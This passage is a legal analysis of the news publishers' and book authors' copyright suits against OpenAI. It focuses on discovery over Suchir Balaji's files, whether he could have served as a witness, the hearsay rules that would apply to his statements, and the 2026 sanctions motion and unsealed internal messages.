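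No ruling on the request to search Balaji's files appears in the published orders or press coverage. Wang had told the lawyers to settle disagreements over custodians themselves if they could, so OpenAI could have agreed to search Balaji's account without a written order, or the plaintiffs could have dropped his name in exchange for someone else's. The public record does not show whether OpenAI searched his files for this case or gave the News Plaintiffs anything from them.

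Sutskever's role is easier to follow than Balaji's. In January 2026, Brook and Nelson (2026), two of the plaintiffs' lawyers, asked Wang to make OpenAI hand over two memos by Sutskever and the full transcript of his deposition in a separate lawsuit involving Elon Musk. They wanted these before questioning him under oath on 24 February. The plaintiffs were therefore seeking particular documents and testimony from Sutskever, and nothing comparable has appeared for Balaji.

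### The book authors' request and the California court

Lawyers for a group of book authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, also sought Balaji's records, according to a court filing that the Associated Press cited. Silverman had sued in federal court in San Francisco, where the judge combined her case with the novelist Paul Tremblay's. That litigation was separate from the Authors Guild's suit in New York. The AP does not give the date of the request or say whether the authors wanted OpenAI's files, Balaji's own papers or both.

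The California court kept tighter control over discovery than Wang did. In July 2024, it refused to give the authors a say in choosing OpenAI's search terms because it feared "too many future delays and disputes over methodology and search term formulation" (*Order re Discovery Dispute Letter Briefs*).

Magistrate Judge Robert Illman took a similar approach to custodians in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Discovery Dispute Letter Brief* (2025). The authors suing OpenAI wanted to add Katie Mayer, who managed an OpenAI team called "Microsoft", as a custodian. They said they had learned from documents already produced that she played a large part in running OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft, and that she was likely to have unique and relevant information.

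Illman refused the request on 27 February 2025. The case already had 28 custodians, which he said was more than a court would normally allow, and he had warned the authors that they would need new information to justify adding more. The authors had to identify particular documents, or a category of information, that Mayer had and the other 28 did not, rather than rely on the importance of Mayer's job.

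If the authors had asked to search Balaji's files at that stage, his work on GPT-4 would probably not have been enough reason either, since colleagues on the same project might have had the same messages. Evidence that he had written down his doubts, or had warned a manager who was not on the list, would have been a stronger reason to search them. But Illman did not name the 28 custodians, so Balaji may already have been one of them.

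His decision is also weak evidence of how Wang would have ruled in New York three months earlier. Illman wrote that the authors' argument for adding Mayer might have succeeded at an earlier phase of discovery, and the Times asked to add Balaji while Wang was still considering whom to add. In April 2025, the California authors' suit moved to New York as part of the combined litigation, and Wang took over its discovery disputes.

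## Whether Balaji was a key witness, and what the plaintiffs rely on now

Police found Balaji dead on 26 November 2024. San Francisco's medical examiner ruled the death a suicide and, Fortune (2025) reported, confirmed the ruling in February 2025. Balaji's parents dispute it.

By then the Times had asked for a search of his files, but he had not given evidence in any of the copyright cases. News reports still came to describe him as a witness against OpenAI.

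### From custodian to witness

The Mercury News, one of the newspapers suing OpenAI, wrote that information Balaji held was expected to play a key part in lawsuits against the company. Within days, PetaPixel's *OpenAI Whistleblower Found Dead in San Francisco Apartment* (2024) cited the newspaper as saying that Balaji himself was expected to "play a key part". The claims differ because lawyers can find useful documents in the files of someone who never testifies.

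The Associated Press was more careful. O'Brien (2024), in *OpenAI whistleblower found dead at home aged 26*, noted that nobody had taken Balaji's deposition (questioning under oath before trial). But The Guardian ran the AP's story under a headline saying he "was being considered as witness against company". By February 2025, Garfinkle and Schwartz were reporting that the Times had "named Balaji as a witness" and that he had been prepared to testify. Other accounts called him a "custodial witness", which conflates the roles of custodian and witness.

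These reports had some basis. Balaji told the AP that he would "try to testify" in the strongest copyright cases, and he considered the Times's suit the "most serious". His willingness mattered because a trial subpoena generally reaches only people who live or work within 100 miles of the courthouse. The Times could not have forced Balaji, who lived in San Francisco, to appear in Manhattan, but it could have deposed him near his home and used the recording at trial.

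No public document shows that the Times took up his offer. Parties normally list their trial witnesses shortly before trial, and in November 2024 these parties were still arguing over whose files to search. The Times may have named Balaji in the private lists of people with relevant knowledge that each side gives the other early in a lawsuit. But the filing that reporters cited was a request to add a custodian, a person whose files would be searched.

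The Fortune article that called Balaji a witness also said he had disclosed no new inside information. Bradley Hulbert, a lawyer, told Fortune that the Times would probably have used Balaji's testimony "for color" before a jury.

That estimate may be too low. The two sides disagree about how OpenAI chose its training data, which Balaji knew about firsthand. The New York Times alleges that the defendants gave its articles "particular emphasis" when they built their models. OpenAI says it wanted a broad range of text and did not target news or any other category. Balaji had helped organize the data for GPT-4, so he might have been able to tell a jury which account was right, at least for that model. But his public statements do not address this dispute, and his answer could have helped OpenAI.

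### What the rules of evidence allow

The Federal Rules of Evidence determine what a jury may hear. They also matter at summary judgment, where a party can rely only on material that it could present in admissible form at trial. The main obstacle to using Balaji's words is the rule against hearsay. Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers to prove that what it says is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side cannot cross-examine the speaker.

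Messages Balaji wrote at OpenAI would be the easiest to use. Under Rule 801(d)(2)(D), an employee's statement is not hearsay when an opponent offers it against the employer, if the employee made it while working there and it concerned a matter within the scope of the job. The employee does not have to testify, so Balaji's death would not keep such a message out of evidence.

Suppose that in 2022 Balaji had written to a colleague that the team was collecting articles from behind a paywall. The Times could offer the message as OpenAI's statement because it would concern his own work. If he had written that the collection was illegal, OpenAI could object that legal judgments were not part of a researcher's job. The Times could still offer the message to show that the recipient had been warned. A private note that nobody else read would be much weaker evidence of what managers knew.

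These examples are hypothetical, and no such message from Balaji has become public.

Balaji published his essay and spoke to the Times after he left OpenAI, so Rule 801(d)(2)(D) does not cover either statement. Both would be hearsay if the Times offered them to prove that ChatGPT takes readers from publishers. The newspaper article has a further problem because it is a reporter's account of what Balaji said.

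The Times could try two exceptions to the hearsay rule. Rule 804(b)(3) admits a dead person's statement if it was so damaging to the speaker's interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if it were true. Balaji's admission that he helped collect the data might qualify, because it could have exposed him to a legal claim. His criticism of OpenAI probably would not, because the Supreme Court limited the exception in *Williamson v. United States* (1994) to the parts of a statement that incriminate the speaker. Rule 807 allows other trustworthy hearsay, but only if it is more probative than any other evidence the party can reasonably obtain, and the Times now has messages from people who ran the products.

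The Times could also offer the interview simply to show that OpenAI had heard the accusation by October 2024. This would add little, because the Times had sued the company ten months earlier.

Even if Balaji had testified at trial, he could not have told the jury that OpenAI's copying was unlawful. The Second Circuit held in *Marx & Co. v. Diners' Club* (1977) that witnesses may not give legal conclusions, because explaining the law is the judge's job. He could have described what he had seen. To present his information-theory analysis as expert evidence, he would have had to convince the judge that the method was reliable, and he himself had called it "pretty rough".

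The publishers' lawyers can still use his reasoning. Because a legal argument is not evidence, they can make the same points about *Warhol* or market substitution in a brief without mentioning him.

**Testimony.** Federal Rule of Evidence 804(b)(1) lets a party use earlier testimony from someone who has since died. The testimony must come from a trial, hearing or deposition, and the opponent must have had an opportunity to question the person then, with a motive similar to the one it has now. Balaji's interviews do not qualify, because he was not under oath and OpenAI's lawyers could not question him. The AP reported that he had not been deposed, so the Times appears to have no testimony from him to use.

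### The 2026 filings

The public text of the News Plaintiffs' July 2026 sanctions motion never names Balaji. His name is also absent from the opening account of the claims and parties in the Times's proposed amended complaint, and from OpenAI's summary of the evidence in its summary judgment brief. These documents are heavily redacted and have thousands of pages of exhibits, so he may appear elsewhere in the record. But the parties rely on other people in the passages that set out their main points.

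The book authors' case illustrates how a former employee's words can matter without the employee appearing in court. Their summary judgment brief (Class Plaintiffs, 2026) begins with a May 2020 statement by Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director. The public version redacts his words, but the plaintiffs describe them as a blunt admission about the threat to human writers. In November 2025, the plaintiffs had asked for a search of Clark's files. The brief does not make clear whether the statement came from that search, but lawyers add custodians in the hope of finding documents like it.

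The same brief has more direct evidence of willful infringement. It alleges that OpenAI employees downloaded books from Library Genesis, a pirate site, starting in late 2018, and understood that the source was illegal. It also says that OpenAI hid the source in its paper on GPT-3, an earlier model, by renaming "Libgen1" and "Libgen2" to "Books1" and "Books2". The brief attributes the downloads to three employees, none of them Balaji. He was a summer intern in 2018 and returned only after the GPT-3 paper came out in 2020. This evidence concerns books, so it does not establish that OpenAI knew its use of news articles was unlawful.

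### The July 2026 sanctions motion

The News Plaintiffs (2026) based their sanctions motion largely on the testimony of Vincent Monaco, an employee OpenAI chose to testify on its behalf under Rule 30(b)(6). Such a witness must learn what the company knows and answer for it, so the publishers can question OpenAI even when an employee with first-hand knowledge is unavailable.

Judge Wang found that Monaco "was not sufficiently prepared" for his first deposition, in January 2026, and that the pattern of objections and his answers had obstructed the questioning, according to MLex's *OpenAI witness wasn't prepared, will sit for extra deposition, US judge rules* (2026). She ordered at least three and a half more hours of deposition.

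The publishers say Monaco contradicted what OpenAI had told the court at the second deposition, on 8 April. In September 2024, OpenAI's lawyers had said it had no tools for searching its training data efficiently. In 2025, it said it could not search a large collection of ChatGPT conversations for particular content without building a new system. But according to the publishers, by June 2023 OpenAI had already assembled 78 million conversations with identifying details removed, and had built tools to search training data and test for copied text.

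OpenAI's Project Giraffe began in May 2022 and produced a filter to stop its models from repeating copyrighted text. Either side could use the project to argue about whether any infringement was willful. The publishers can argue that OpenAI built the filter because it knew its models copied articles, while OpenAI can argue that the filter was a responsible attempt to prevent infringement. Balaji worked at OpenAI during much of this period, but the motion's public text does not connect him to the project.

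The dispute also concerns the sample of 20 million conversations in which OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim reproductions. The publishers say that OpenAI deleted or replaced about a tenth of the conversations chosen for this sample, and that it first handed them over with 19 billion redactions. Wang called that version "unusable", and OpenAI later supplied one with fewer redactions.

The News Plaintiffs want Judge Stein to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. They also want him to find that the full logs show, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" use of their articles in ChatGPT's answers, to instruct the jury to accept this, and to order payment of their costs. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026) reports that 17 media organizations made the request.

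OpenAI had argued in earlier filings and hearings that Project Giraffe's tests addressed a different question from the publishers', that searching and producing the logs would be burdensome, and that users' privacy was at stake. It also said in May 2026 that the publishers had been able to inspect the 78 million conversations since April 2025.

The missing tenth of the sample cannot by itself explain why OpenAI's expert found so few copies. Even if verbatim copying had been ten times as common there as in the rest of the sample, the two million missing conversations would have added only about 24 examples. The publishers' stronger complaint is that the sample underrepresents answers for which ChatGPT fetched current web pages, and that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of other conversations, making them impossible to search.

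### The messages unsealed in September 2026

A memorandum by the publishers that became public on 17 September 2026 includes some of the internal messages they rely on. Katz (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an 'Existential Threat'* that Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, had written that AI products were already "largely substitutive" and would become more so as they improved. The memorandum also quotes Brent Hecht, Microsoft's director of applied science, who called the alleged copying "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions".

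The publishers argue that these messages show both companies knew their products would compete with journalism. Turley's message is the more useful one against OpenAI. He wrote it about his own product while working there, so it should count as the company's statement under Rule 801(d)(2)(D). It also uses the language of the fourth fair use factor, market effect.

Hecht's remark is more dramatic, and Deccan Chronicle put the accusation of theft in a headline, *New York Times Alleges Microsoft, OpenAI Knew Using News Content Was Theft* (2026). Because Hecht worked for Microsoft, the same rule lets the plaintiffs use his words against Microsoft, but OpenAI can object that they are hearsay if they are used against it. A judge could admit them and tell the jury to consider them only against Microsoft.

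Neither message settles whether the infringement was willful, because a company can know that its product will take customers from a newspaper and still believe the law allows it. Hecht's comment is stronger evidence, since "theft" suggests he thought the copying was wrong, but one scientist's opinion does not establish what Microsoft's decision-makers believed. A warning written after a model was trained is also weak evidence of what the company knew when it made the copies.

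Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case*, summarized reactions collected by the trade publication Digiday. Alan Chapell, a privacy consultant, thought Turley's description "likely eviscerates the fair use defense". Another lawyer considered the documents damaging but not decisive, because courts have treated some AI training as transformative. The second view is more persuasive, because Turley's message is relevant to market harm but does not rebut OpenAI's argument that the training served a new purpose.

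The memorandum also cites testimony by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who acknowledged that chatbots can give people information without sending them to its source. Danielle Coffey, head of the News/Media Alliance, a publishers' group that supports the plaintiffs in court, said this strengthened the Times's case.

OpenAI's main answer on substitution is in the brief it filed on 4 September, before the messages became public. OpenAI argues there that ChatGPT has not reduced traffic to the publishers' sites or hurt their finances. It says the publishers' experts criticized its economist's browsing study but produced no study of their own showing a decline. It also says that the Times's revenue has grown substantially since ChatGPT's release, that Ziff Davis's rose by 3.5 percent in 2025, and that the Times and the Daily News papers use OpenAI's models themselves.

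This is a serious reply, but rising revenue does not rule out harm, because the Times might have grown faster without ChatGPT and the fourth factor also covers potential markets. However, Turley's phrase does not distinguish between readers who wanted only the facts, which copyright does not protect, and readers who wanted the article.

### How this evidence compares with Balaji's argument

Turley's message supports the central claim of Balaji's essay, that chatbots can replace the sources they learned from. The message is better evidence for the publishers because it was private, it comes from the person in charge of the product, and they can probably use it in court. It is also about publishers, whose losses the News Plaintiffs have to show, while Balaji relied on the fall in Chegg's share price and a study of Stack Overflow.

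The new material also bears on Balaji's point about lost licensing fees. Abu-Fadel reports that Microsoft and OpenAI priced content and exchanged it with each other. David Buttle, who founded a coalition of publishers that sells licenses, said this showed that the content "has a market price". This evidence helps the publishers show that a market exists, but the argument about lost fees is still circular.

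Balaji's essay conceded that ChatGPT's answers rarely contain close copies, as OpenAI also argues. The News Plaintiffs are now asking Judge Stein to find the opposite. If Balaji had lived to testify for them, OpenAI's lawyers would have had good reason to ask him about that concession.
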